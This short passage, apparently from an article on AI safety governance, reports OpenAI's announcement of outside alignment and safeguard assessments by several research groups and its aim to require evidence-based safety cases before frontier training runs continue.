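Outside testers could independently supply some of that evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The company also wants structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an aspiration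 and accepts that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability brings complexity that developers did not design.
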